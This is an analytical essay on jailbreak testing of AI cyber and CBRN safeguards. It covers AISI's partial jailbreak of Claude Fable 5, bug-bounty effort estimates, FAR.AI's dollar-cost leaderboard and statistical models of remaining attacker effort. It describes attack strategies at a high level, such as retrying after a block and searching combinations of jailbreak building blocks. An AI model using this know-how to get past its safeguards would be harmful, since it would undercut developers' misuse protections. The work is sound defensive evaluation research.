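A method that works on 6 of 10 target requests would pass OpenAI's first screening and barely satisfy Anthropic's "most or all", but it would fail the definition used by Clymer and colleagues. If the tester tried all ten requests, the method belongs with attacks that work on some requests but not the whole class. Ten requests are also a small sample. If they were selected at random from the class, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 26% to 88%.

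The pattern of failures can be more informative than the total. If all four failed requests were for malware, the method might be universal for a smaller class that excludes malware. The quality of the answers matters too. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for one as helpful as an unrestricted model's. Six perfect answers and four refusals add up to 6, but so do ten mediocre answers graded 0.6. The mediocre answers would suggest that the attack is broad enough but its answers aren't helpful enough.

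In another case, an attack gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step of a 30-step task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a block is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But if the attacker can go back one step after a block and try again, the task takes only about 33 attempted steps on average, and the attack is nearly complete. If each block ends the session, the attacker needs about 24 sessions on average, and the developer gets many chances to notice and ban the account. The same attack could therefore look weak in Anthropic's bug bounty, where participants couldn't go back after a block, and strong when used by its automated attacker, which could. A tester should report the success rate along with what happens after a block.

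Finally, suppose a tester finishes a universal jailbreak on Tuesday, the developer changes the classifiers on Wednesday, and the model launches on Thursday. How to categorize the finding depends on why the developer made the change. If the developer only wanted fewer false alarms, the tester has an attack on an earlier version, and there is no particular reason to expect that it stopped working. Running it once more would settle most of the uncertainty. If the developer was responding to the attack, the change is a fix that nobody has re-tested. Running the old attack again would then settle much less, because the developer may have trained the new classifiers on its prompts, and the tester would need time to try variants.

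## Claude Fable 5: partial progress reported at launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still attacking its cyber safeguards. AISI already had a jailbreak that worked on single questions and had partly extended it to longer tasks. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day, so there is a public record of how a developer and the press described an unfinished attack. Three days later, the US government forced the model offline because of a separate, much narrower bypass that Amazon had found.

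### What AISI tested and what it found

AISI tested the model's hacking skills separately from its safeguards. For the skills test, it used early versions of Mythos 5, the configuration without Fable 5's extra cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside. In Anthropic's own test on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers trigger. An attacker who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have access to Mythos 5's abilities instead of Opus 4.8's.

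For the safeguards test, Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version and let it choose how to attack. The safeguards screen all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, whose output helps determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic had weighted the safeguards' training data toward long agentic tasks because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

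AISI combined manual and automated jailbreaking, and had cybersecurity experts probe the system. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single offensive cybersecurity questions, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it had extended the jailbreak to agentic tasks, where it sometimes got the model to complete several malicious steps. AISI could not reliably get the model to complete a full long task. AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic published, and said only that the changes "may enable it to succeed in this setting".

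The attack slowed down on long tasks, where Anthropic had concentrated its training data, which is some evidence that the training worked. But long agentic tasks were a new setting for AISI's jailbreak testing, so AISI had to adapt its methods substantially and presumably spent some of the two days doing that. AISI warned that, for this reason, the time and effort didn't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards were relative to others. Its two days on Fable 5 therefore can't be compared with the six hours it needed for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. AISI also didn't state how many people took part, so outsiders can't convert the days into expert hours.

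The phrase "multiple steps" is hard to interpret because AISI's summary gives neither the number of steps nor how often the jailbreak worked. Five malicious steps would be a much weaker result than fifty. Anthropic ran Fable 5 without a jailbreak on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Many of the early turns may have been harmless preparation, such as reading source code, whereas AISI described the steps it obtained as malicious.

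Anthropic's own rough standard was that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it didn't define failure. The safeguards failed within hours if answering single dangerous questions counts. If only a universal jailbreak on long tasks counts, AISI had not tested long enough by launch to determine whether they met the standard.

### The bug bounty and the other tests

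Anthropic ran a bug bounty for Fable 5 with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5, participants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic believed this amounted to roughly 1,000 hours of effort, which is its best-known figure for the model. The participants found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks with legitimate uses.

However, participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Only the private part of the bounty targeted Fable 5 itself. It drew 2,000 submissions, none successful, and Anthropic gave no estimate of the hours spent on them. Anthropic acknowledged that its identity checks on participants and the program's short duration had limited the number of submissions.

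The public figures also work out to about 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests that many attempts were quick variations and that AISI's approach of developing one method over several days was probably rare. A bounty that rewards working jailbreaks also gives participants little reason to report unfinished ones, so a count of zero universal jailbreaks reveals almost nothing about how much partial progress they made. Anthropic later continued the private part as hourly paid work because it was so difficult that participants might have lost interest. Participants paid by the hour should be more likely to report unfinished attacks.

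Anthropic's internal test provides better evidence that the safeguards had improved, because it used the same attacker on several models. The attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, which had up to 400 turns to talk the target model into completing a short cyber task. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The tasks were mostly simple, though, and Anthropic noted in its launch post that some only involved encrypting files on a remote server.

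Two of the smaller testing companies had results relevant to AISI's. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks it was given. Besides its Firefox exploit, Trajectory Labs spent about five days on a published jailbreaking technique. It found no universal jailbreak, but it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks. That closely resembles AISI's result, although Trajectory Labs tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards.

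AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the final launch version of Fable 5, but their results differed, probably because AISI wrote a new jailbreak while the partner tried 30 public ones and got nothing. The safeguards were apparently very strong against people who copy known attacks, but experts developing their own could get answers to single questions within hours. On long tasks, the safeguards held for as long as anyone had tried to break them, which was about two days in AISI's case.

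### Where the caveat survived

Anthropic described these results several times over the next three weeks. The fullest account was a passage AISI supplied for the system card. The later descriptions, including Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), were much shorter.

| Where and when | On universal jailbreaks | On AISI's progress |
|---|---|---|
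| Anthropic, system card, AISI's passage, June 9 | AISI had not reliably completed long agentic tasks | What worked, how long it took, what AISI was trying next, and the limits of the result |
| Anthropic, system card, executive summary, June 9 | Breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, launch post, June 9 | Outside testers had found none on long agentic tasks "so far" | AISI "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window" |
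| Anthropic, statement on the suspension, June 12 | No testers had "yet" found one | Not mentioned, although AISI appears in the list of testers |
| Anthropic, redeployment post, June 30 | Nobody had discovered one at the time of writing | Not mentioned, although expert researchers "continue to red-team it" |

The sentence in the launch post is accurate, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it in an announcement that most customers would read. But it leaves out that AISI's jailbreak already worked on single questions, and its footnote only defines a universal jailbreak. A little later in the post, Anthropic reported the unnamed partner's finding that Fable 5 complied with zero harmful single-turn requests. Someone who read only the post would probably conclude that Fable 5 was safest on single questions, when AISI had got past the safeguards there in a few hours.

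Anthropic's June 12 statement left out the caveat about AISI's partial progress. It still implied, with the word "yet", that someone might find a universal jailbreak, and it said this was likely to happen eventually, but that general prediction doesn't tell the reader that a government institute was partway through building one. Anthropic was answering a government order about a different finding, so it had little reason to bring up AISI's. Even so, it named AISI among the testers whose thousands of hours of work, it said, showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic's internal test supports such a comparison with earlier Claude models, but AISI had explicitly said that its own test did not.

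The June 12 statement also contains a claim that is hard to reconcile with the system card. Anthropic said the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either entirely benign responses or minor findings that gave attackers no benefit specific to a Mythos-class model. The system card, published three days earlier, included AISI's account of a jailbreak that got answers to offensive questions and sometimes several malicious steps. Both can be true if Anthropic meant only reports that arrived after launch, or if weaker models could have given AISI the same help, but Anthropic didn't say which.

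Press reports varied just as much. SC Media kept nearly every detail, including the few hours, the two days and the extension to multi-step tasks. It was less careful with Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit. The lab had spent its five days adapting the exploit to the launch configuration, but SC Media described it as involving an earlier version of the safeguards.

ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that outside red-teaming groups "also failed to find universal jailbreaks". The quotation omitted the restriction to long tasks and did not mention AISI. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had not specified whether testers found partial jailbreaks, although Anthropic did so in both the launch post and the system card. Both outlets quote sentences from Anthropic that differ from the published launch post, so the journalists may have worked from an advance text that lacked the clause about AISI, rather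 than cutting that caveat themselves.

Later stories followed Anthropic's later wording. After the suspension, Quartz (2026) listed AISI among the testers and reported that none had found a universal jailbreak, also dropping the "yet". In July, The Decoder reported that nobody had found one by the time of release. These statements are true, but a reader could reasonably take them to mean that AISI had finished its test and found nothing.

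### Amazon's report and the export-control order

Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier models.

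The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their finding differed from AISI's in scope, completeness and timing. AISI was trying to build a universal jailbreak for long offensive tasks and had not finished. Amazon's researchers had a finished method, but it produced only some vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration. AISI's results were in the system card when the model launched, whereas the government learned of Amazon's report afterwards. Anthropic has not described any connection between the two, and it understood the order to rest on the Amazon report alone.

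A third claim came in the same week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker said they had jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. In mid-June, "Fable 5 has been jailbroken" could have referred to any of the three claims.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Amazon's finding justified taking the model away from its users. Most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which said that the directive cited national security authorities without giving details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

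Anthropic first argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were already known and fairly simple, and that weaker models could reproduce the results. It later named some of these models, saying that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the exploit demonstration.

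This is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the method they used. The government could reasonably ask whether a bypass that works on a vulnerability any model can find would also work on one that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing weaker models on the easy cases doesn't answer that. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to a Mythos-class model and gave access to only one borderline behavior, but its post doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

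Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only that vulnerabilities had been identified, and on June 30 it added the exploit code. Anthropic says in its explanation of the cyber classifiers that it blocks automatic exploit generation, so in that one case the safeguards let through something of a kind they were supposed to stop, even if the exploit was harmless. Anthropic called all of it routine defensive work.

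Anthropic's second argument was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model, as the order implied, developers would essentially have to stop releasing frontier models. This argument is more persuasive than the first because it doesn't depend on how far Amazon's technique could be pushed, and there is strong evidence that narrow jailbreaks are everywhere. It would not apply to a model for which someone had completed a universal jailbreak. Of the two findings, only AISI's was heading toward a universal jailbreak, but the order came in response to Amazon's.

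Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this to happen under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with Amazon. Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, on June 30 it lifted the export controls, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned for users worldwide.

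The model returned with the new classifier, which targets the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the technique still gets through, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The classifier also raised more false alarms, after users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which is notable because CAISI is part of the government that had just suspended the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it doesn't give the hours spent, methods or results, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI had made partial progress of its own.

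These events probably disrupted AISI's work. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, which as written covered most of the staff of a British institute. Anthropic had also shut the models off for all customers. Unless AISI had an exemption that neither side has mentioned, its "ongoing" test stopped three days after launch and could not resume for almost three weeks. When access returned, the safeguards had changed. Anthropic designed the new classifier to stop Amazon's technique, so it may not have affected AISI's attack, but AISI would have had to check.

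### Whether AISI finished the attack

Nothing Anthropic published about Fable 5 between the launch and the start of September shows whether AISI completed its attack. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and June 25, and its list of changes includes spelling corrections and a repaired link but no update to AISI's results. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which implies that AISI had not succeeded by then, or at least had not told Anthropic so. This is not very informative, because the model had been offline for most of the time since launch.

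The next evidence is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1. It contains no AISI safeguard results for Fable 5.1 and no follow-up results for Fable 5. AISI did not get to test the new model's Mythos 5.1 configuration before release. Anthropic had earlier said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but now wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.

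The new wording rules out less than the old. On the severity scale Anthropic had proposed in the meantime, a jailbreak is critical only if it is universal, easy to turn into an attack, and easy for a criminal to obtain. Anthropic gives a technique the lowest score for ease of discovery if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. AISI could therefore have finished a universal jailbreak over the summer and reported it privately, and Anthropic's September statement would still be true. The change may have nothing to do with AISI, since Anthropic was adopting its new scale throughout the card, but the September statement does not confirm that the attack failed.

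AISI's own publications don't show whether it finished the Fable 5 jailbreak either. Posts that the AI Security Institute listed in the summer of 2026 include an assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills, a report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents during a cyber test, and early lessons from attacking developers' internal monitoring systems, but none of these follows up on the jailbreak. AISI may have finished the attack and kept it confidential while Anthropic fixed the weakness, or it may have gotten stuck or moved its staff to newer models. The lack of a published follow-up fits each of these explanations about equally well.

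Other testers continued to attack the successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got an exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the most important parts. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. In Anthropic's automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These results make it less likely that the safeguards had a weakness that any competent team would find in a few days. They provide little evidence about AISI's particular method, because there is no sign that either lab had it.

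The original finding would also be difficult to complete now. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. AISI's first jailbreak got answers about vulnerability discovery, among other areas, so some of what counted as a breach in June may be permitted on Fable 5.1.

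## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

AISI warned readers not to treat its two days of testing on Fable 5 as a measure of robustness, but testers do publish such measures for other models. They measure the effort an attack takes in expert hours, queries or dollars.

Expert hours are the most common unit of effort. They also come closest to showing how long a model would delay a skilled attacker, which is what readers usually want to know. But an hour of a leading specialist's time counts the same as a beginner's. The total also leaves out work done by software and anything the tester prepared before timing began.

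Queries are the messages an attacker sends to the model. Developers can count them exactly from their own records, and each one is a chance to notice the attacker and ban the account. But a tester who thinks for an hour and then sends one message adds less to the count than a script that sends ten trivial variations in a second.

Effort reported in dollars usually means the developer's charges for using the model. Unlike hours, dollars can measure the work of automated attackers, but the figure generally omits salaries and the cost of building the attacker's tools.

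### AISI's 40-fold difference

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and over seven hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An attack succeeded if the model complied at a high rate with harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The compliance rate was 98% for the older model and 89% for the newer one.

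The two times cover different kinds of work. Against the older model, the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The newer model required a new attack. If the older model's weakness had not been public, that attack might also have taken hours, and the ratio would have been much smaller. But real attackers can look up public weaknesses too, so the 10 minutes were a fair description of the danger at the time.

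AISI also published times for three other comparisons:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Two recent models from different developers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
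| An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

In the last three comparisons, the jailbroken model had to give forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. This criterion is stricter than the one behind the 40-fold figure, which required only that the model comply, whether or not its answers were correct.

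The subject an attacker asked about made almost as much difference as six months of progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies said this is partly why jailbreaking is so hard to follow from outside. A model can look very robust in its system card, yet people quickly post toxic output from it online because they asked about a subject the developer had defended less.

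AISI gives one time per model and no range, so outsiders can't tell how much the result would have changed with a different tester. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

### Estimating hours from activity logs

The organizer of a bug bounty has to estimate how many hours participants spend, because it can't time them directly as it could its own staff. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for an early version of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer had to be at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 of them actively participated.

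To estimate the hours, Sharma and colleagues divided the program into equal intervals. They counted a participant as working throughout any interval in which that person sent at least one query, then multiplied the number of these intervals by their length.

The estimate depends heavily on the interval length. Suppose a tester sends one query every 10 minutes for eight hours. With 15-minute intervals, every interval contains a query and the estimate is eight hours. With 5-minute intervals, half are empty and the estimate is four hours. Long intervals count the time a tester spends thinking between queries, but they also count a full interval for someone who sends one message and leaves.

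Sharma and colleagues therefore surveyed 69 participants about the hours they had worked and chose the interval length that best reproduced the reported total. Applying that length to all participants gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known claim of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range.

They were unusually careful about the error, repeatedly fitting the method to 45 of the survey respondents and checking its prediction for the other 24. An ordinary 90% interval, which leaves out 5% of the simulated estimates at each end, would have been far too narrow. To capture the true total in 90% of these checks, they could leave out only about 0.05% at each end.

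Even the wider interval doesn't cover every source of error. People may overstate how long they worked, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the estimate. The researchers paid $50 for each survey response whatever the answer, which removes the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but respondents could still misremember their hours. Automated queries were a minor problem, since the mean changed by less than 150 hours when the researchers excluded queries sent too quickly to have plausibly come from a person.

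No participant got adequate answers to all ten questions. But the classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so participants spent those hours attacking a much stricter system than Anthropic could have released.

### What the 2026 study changed

Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested some of its four classifier designs more than others, so its main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

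Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design, or about 0.019 per thousand. Against the final design, they found one in 198,000 queries, or about 0.005 per thousand. The apparent improvement, nearly fourfold, depends on that single finding. If the final design had been no better than the older one, participants would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

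Cunningham and colleagues still estimated hours from logs, this time with 5-minute intervals, and got 1,736 hours for the final design. They give no error range. That is about 114 queries an hour, close to the pace in the Fable 5 bug bounty, so the hours probably include a lot of quick variation.

They also asked participants how long each successful attack had taken to develop. The one vulnerability in the final design took 30 hours. An earlier design had two, one of which took 100 hours and yielded answers to all eight questions. The final design looks stronger by shortest time but weaker by average time, and with so few successes, it is hard to defend choosing either measure.

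The conditions also changed partway through. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the replaced questions and their marking schemes for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also shifted the rewards toward attacks that got answers to more questions. These were sensible improvements to the bounty, but they make it harder to know whether different results came from changes to the safeguards or changes to the test.

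A footnote about one of these later designs gives a reason for caution about all the bounty figures. No participant had found a jailbreak that answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in dollars. In July 2026, the team tested the flagship models of four developers with attacks assembled from 67 mostly public building blocks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects.

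The prices assume a hypothetical attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, needs only one reusable jailbreak and wants to spend as little as possible. This attacker takes a random combination and tries it on eight requests. If it fails on more than half, the attacker discards it and takes another. If it passes, the attacker tries it on about 100 requests to make sure it is reliable, and stops at the first one that reaches 75%. The expected cost is roughly:

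price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one succeeds

For example, if one combination in 50 works and each combination takes an average of 10 attempts at 20 cents an attempt, the expected cost of finding one that works is $100. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates, because a model is less exposed when ten successful attacks are versions of one idea than when they exploit ten separate weaknesses.

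They call a model's safeguards weak in a subject if the cost is under $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | More than $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | More than $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
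| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because it stayed the same however Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. For Grok 4.5 on cyber requests, dividing FAR.AI's total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found gives $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement. The attacker described above would pay $206, and one who skips the quick check on eight requests would pay $954. The highest of these figures is about 40 times the lowest, as large a difference as the one between AISI's two models.

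According to the paper's figures, $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one subject. The announcement also says, incorrectly, that the $58 attack worked across every subject, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Censored observations

Every entry in the strong band is a lower limit on the effort required, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in those cases. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation, meaning that the measurement ended before the event occurred. Similarly, a patient who is still alive after five years in a medical trial has a survival time of "more than five years", which could turn out to be six years or forty.

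A failed search is still informative. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations works, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. An attacker picking from the same pool would then have to try more than 333 on average. Timm and colleagues used this kind of calculation, known as the rule of three, to get their $14,200 figure.

The limit is the same in all 12 cases because it reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, not the strength of each safeguard. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical entries for biology, but one could be a hundred times harder to break than the other. Improving a model's safeguards could also leave its score unchanged. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released after the leaderboard, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both would be listed as "more than $14,200" if nothing in FAR.AI's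 pool worked on either.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a jailbreak, if one exists. This is a little too strong, because their calculation sets a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as those tested.

Hours can be censored in the same way. AISI's seven hours are a complete observation because the attack succeeded. Its two days on Fable 5's long tasks were censored, as were the 20 hours that 10a Labs spent on a ransomware task. Treating censored times as complete makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Suppose a team breaks three models after 2, 6 and 10 hours and runs out of time on a fourth after 10. Ignoring the fourth gives an average of 6 hours, and counting it as broken at 10 hours gives 7. The true average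 is above 7, but the data don't show by how much.

Adding up many people's hours creates the opposite problem. Sharma and colleagues' 4,720 hours came from 183 active participants, an average of about 26 hours each. That is closer to 183 censored observations of 26 hours than to one of 4,720 hours. If an attack takes one person 60 hours of continuous work, a group can log thousands of hours without anyone working long enough to find it.

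The reason testing stopped also matters. The usual statistical methods assume that it had nothing to do with how close the tester was to success, and any estimate of the effort still needed to finish an attack depends on this assumption. A preset end date generally satisfies it, but a bounty often doesn't, because participants who are making no progress tend to leave while the others stay.

### Why the numbers don't transfer between teams

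AISI needed six hours to build a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on the same model about two months after its release and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they were too expensive to run at that scale. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

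FAR.AI's results also measure the effect of skill unusually directly. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one experienced red-teamer chose combinations from the same building blocks, the shares rose to 77% and 46%, about 12 and 26 times as high. The dollar figures don't account for this experience. AISI likewise expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like its expert's, though it hasn't published a measurement.

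Experienced teams can also reuse their earlier attacks. A team that broke a developer's last model may need only an afternoon to adapt its method to the next one, while a newcomer starts from nothing. Their hours could differ by a factor of ten even if both teams report them honestly. A report that gives only the hours spent during the access window makes the safeguards look weaker when the testers are well prepared.

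Automation makes effort harder to measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks while strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards. If researchers spend three months building a tool that then breaks a model overnight, the attack took either three months of expert time or almost none, depending on whether the estimate includes building the tool. The lower estimate is more realistic for the next model because the tool already exists.

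The success criterion can change the result even when the attacks are the same. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, no report met the standard of answering all ten questions at half detail, so the hours are censored. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail, so a standard of seven out of ten would have produced nine successes, and Anthropic could have reported how long each took.

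Comparisons are safest when one team attacks several models in the same period, with the same methods and criterion, as FAR.AI did. Even one team's results are hard to compare over several years, because the team improves. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If AISI still needed seven hours for a new model in 2027, the safeguards might have become much stronger since 2025 while the attackers improved just as fast.

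## Estimating how much effort remains

When testing stops with an attack unfinished, people deciding on a release usually want to know how much longer the attack would have taken. Evaluators can make a rough estimate from the hours spent and the progress made, but it depends heavily on how the chance of success changes during a search. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, where an attack that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in every hour of work. This is probably not quite true of any jailbreak, but it makes it easy to calculate how little a short test can establish, even under simple conditions.

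### A search that found nothing

If the hazard rate is λ per hour, the chance that T hours of work produce no success is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λ ≈ 3/T, so testers who have had no success after T hours can be 95% confident that λ is below about 3/T. Since the average time to success is 1/λ, they can be equally confident that it is more than about T/3 hours. FAR.AI's rule of three is the same calculation with attempts in place of hours.

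A failed 24-hour search therefore rules out only average times to success below 8 hours, and a failed 1,000-hour search rules out only those below about 334 hours. An attack that takes 8 hours on average has a 95% chance of succeeding within 24, so a team that found nothing in 24 hours can't rule out a 95% chance of success in the next 24. Likewise, after a failed search of any length, a team can't rule out a 95% chance that another search of the same length would succeed.

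To forecast what would happen with more time, testers also need a prior view of which hazard rates are plausible. If they considered every rate equally plausible before testing, then after T hours without success, the chance of success within another t hours is t/(T + t). After 24 hours without success, that is 25% for another eight hours and 50% for another 24. This prior gives a lot of weight to high rates, so testers with good reason to expect strong safeguards should forecast a lower chance. After a short test, the forecast may depend more on the prior than on the test.

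### Why pooled hours mislead

Many attacks require several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose an attack has five steps and each takes one person 20 hours on average, with a constant hazard rate within the step. The whole attack then takes one person 100 hours on average. If 100 people work on it separately for 10 hours each, each person has about a 0.017% chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one of them finishes is about 1.7%. One person working for the same total of 1,000 hours would almost certainly finish.

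| People working separately | Hours each | Chance that anyone finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 20 | 17% |
| 20 | 50 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Each row adds up to 1,000 hours. Someone who applied the zero-success bound to the failure of 100 people would conclude that the attack takes at least 334 hours on average, more than three times the true figure. The bound doesn't apply because the hazard rate for the whole attack isn't constant. It is almost zero in the first hour, when nobody has completed any steps, and rises as people make progress.

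If the 100 people instead shared every completed step immediately, someone would complete each step after about 12 minutes on average, and the group would finish in about an hour. Real teams are somewhere in between, since some work can't be divided and people take time to understand each other's methods. Participants in a bug bounty compete for rewards, so they have a reason not to share.

Pooled hours are still informative if each person worked long enough. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours each. If they had all worked that long on the five-step attack, the chance of at least one success would have been 86%. With ten steps of the same difficulty, it would have been about 0.02%. The bounty was therefore fairly good evidence against the five-step attack but almost no evidence against the ten-step one.

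### Two steps out of four

Partial progress helps testers estimate the remaining effort. Suppose a tester believes that an attack has four equally difficult steps and has completed two of them in 24 hours. A simple estimate for the other two is another 24 hours. If the hazard rate is constant and the same for every step, the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. However, the 90% prediction interval runs from about 4 to 153 hours, or from half a working day to nearly four working weeks.

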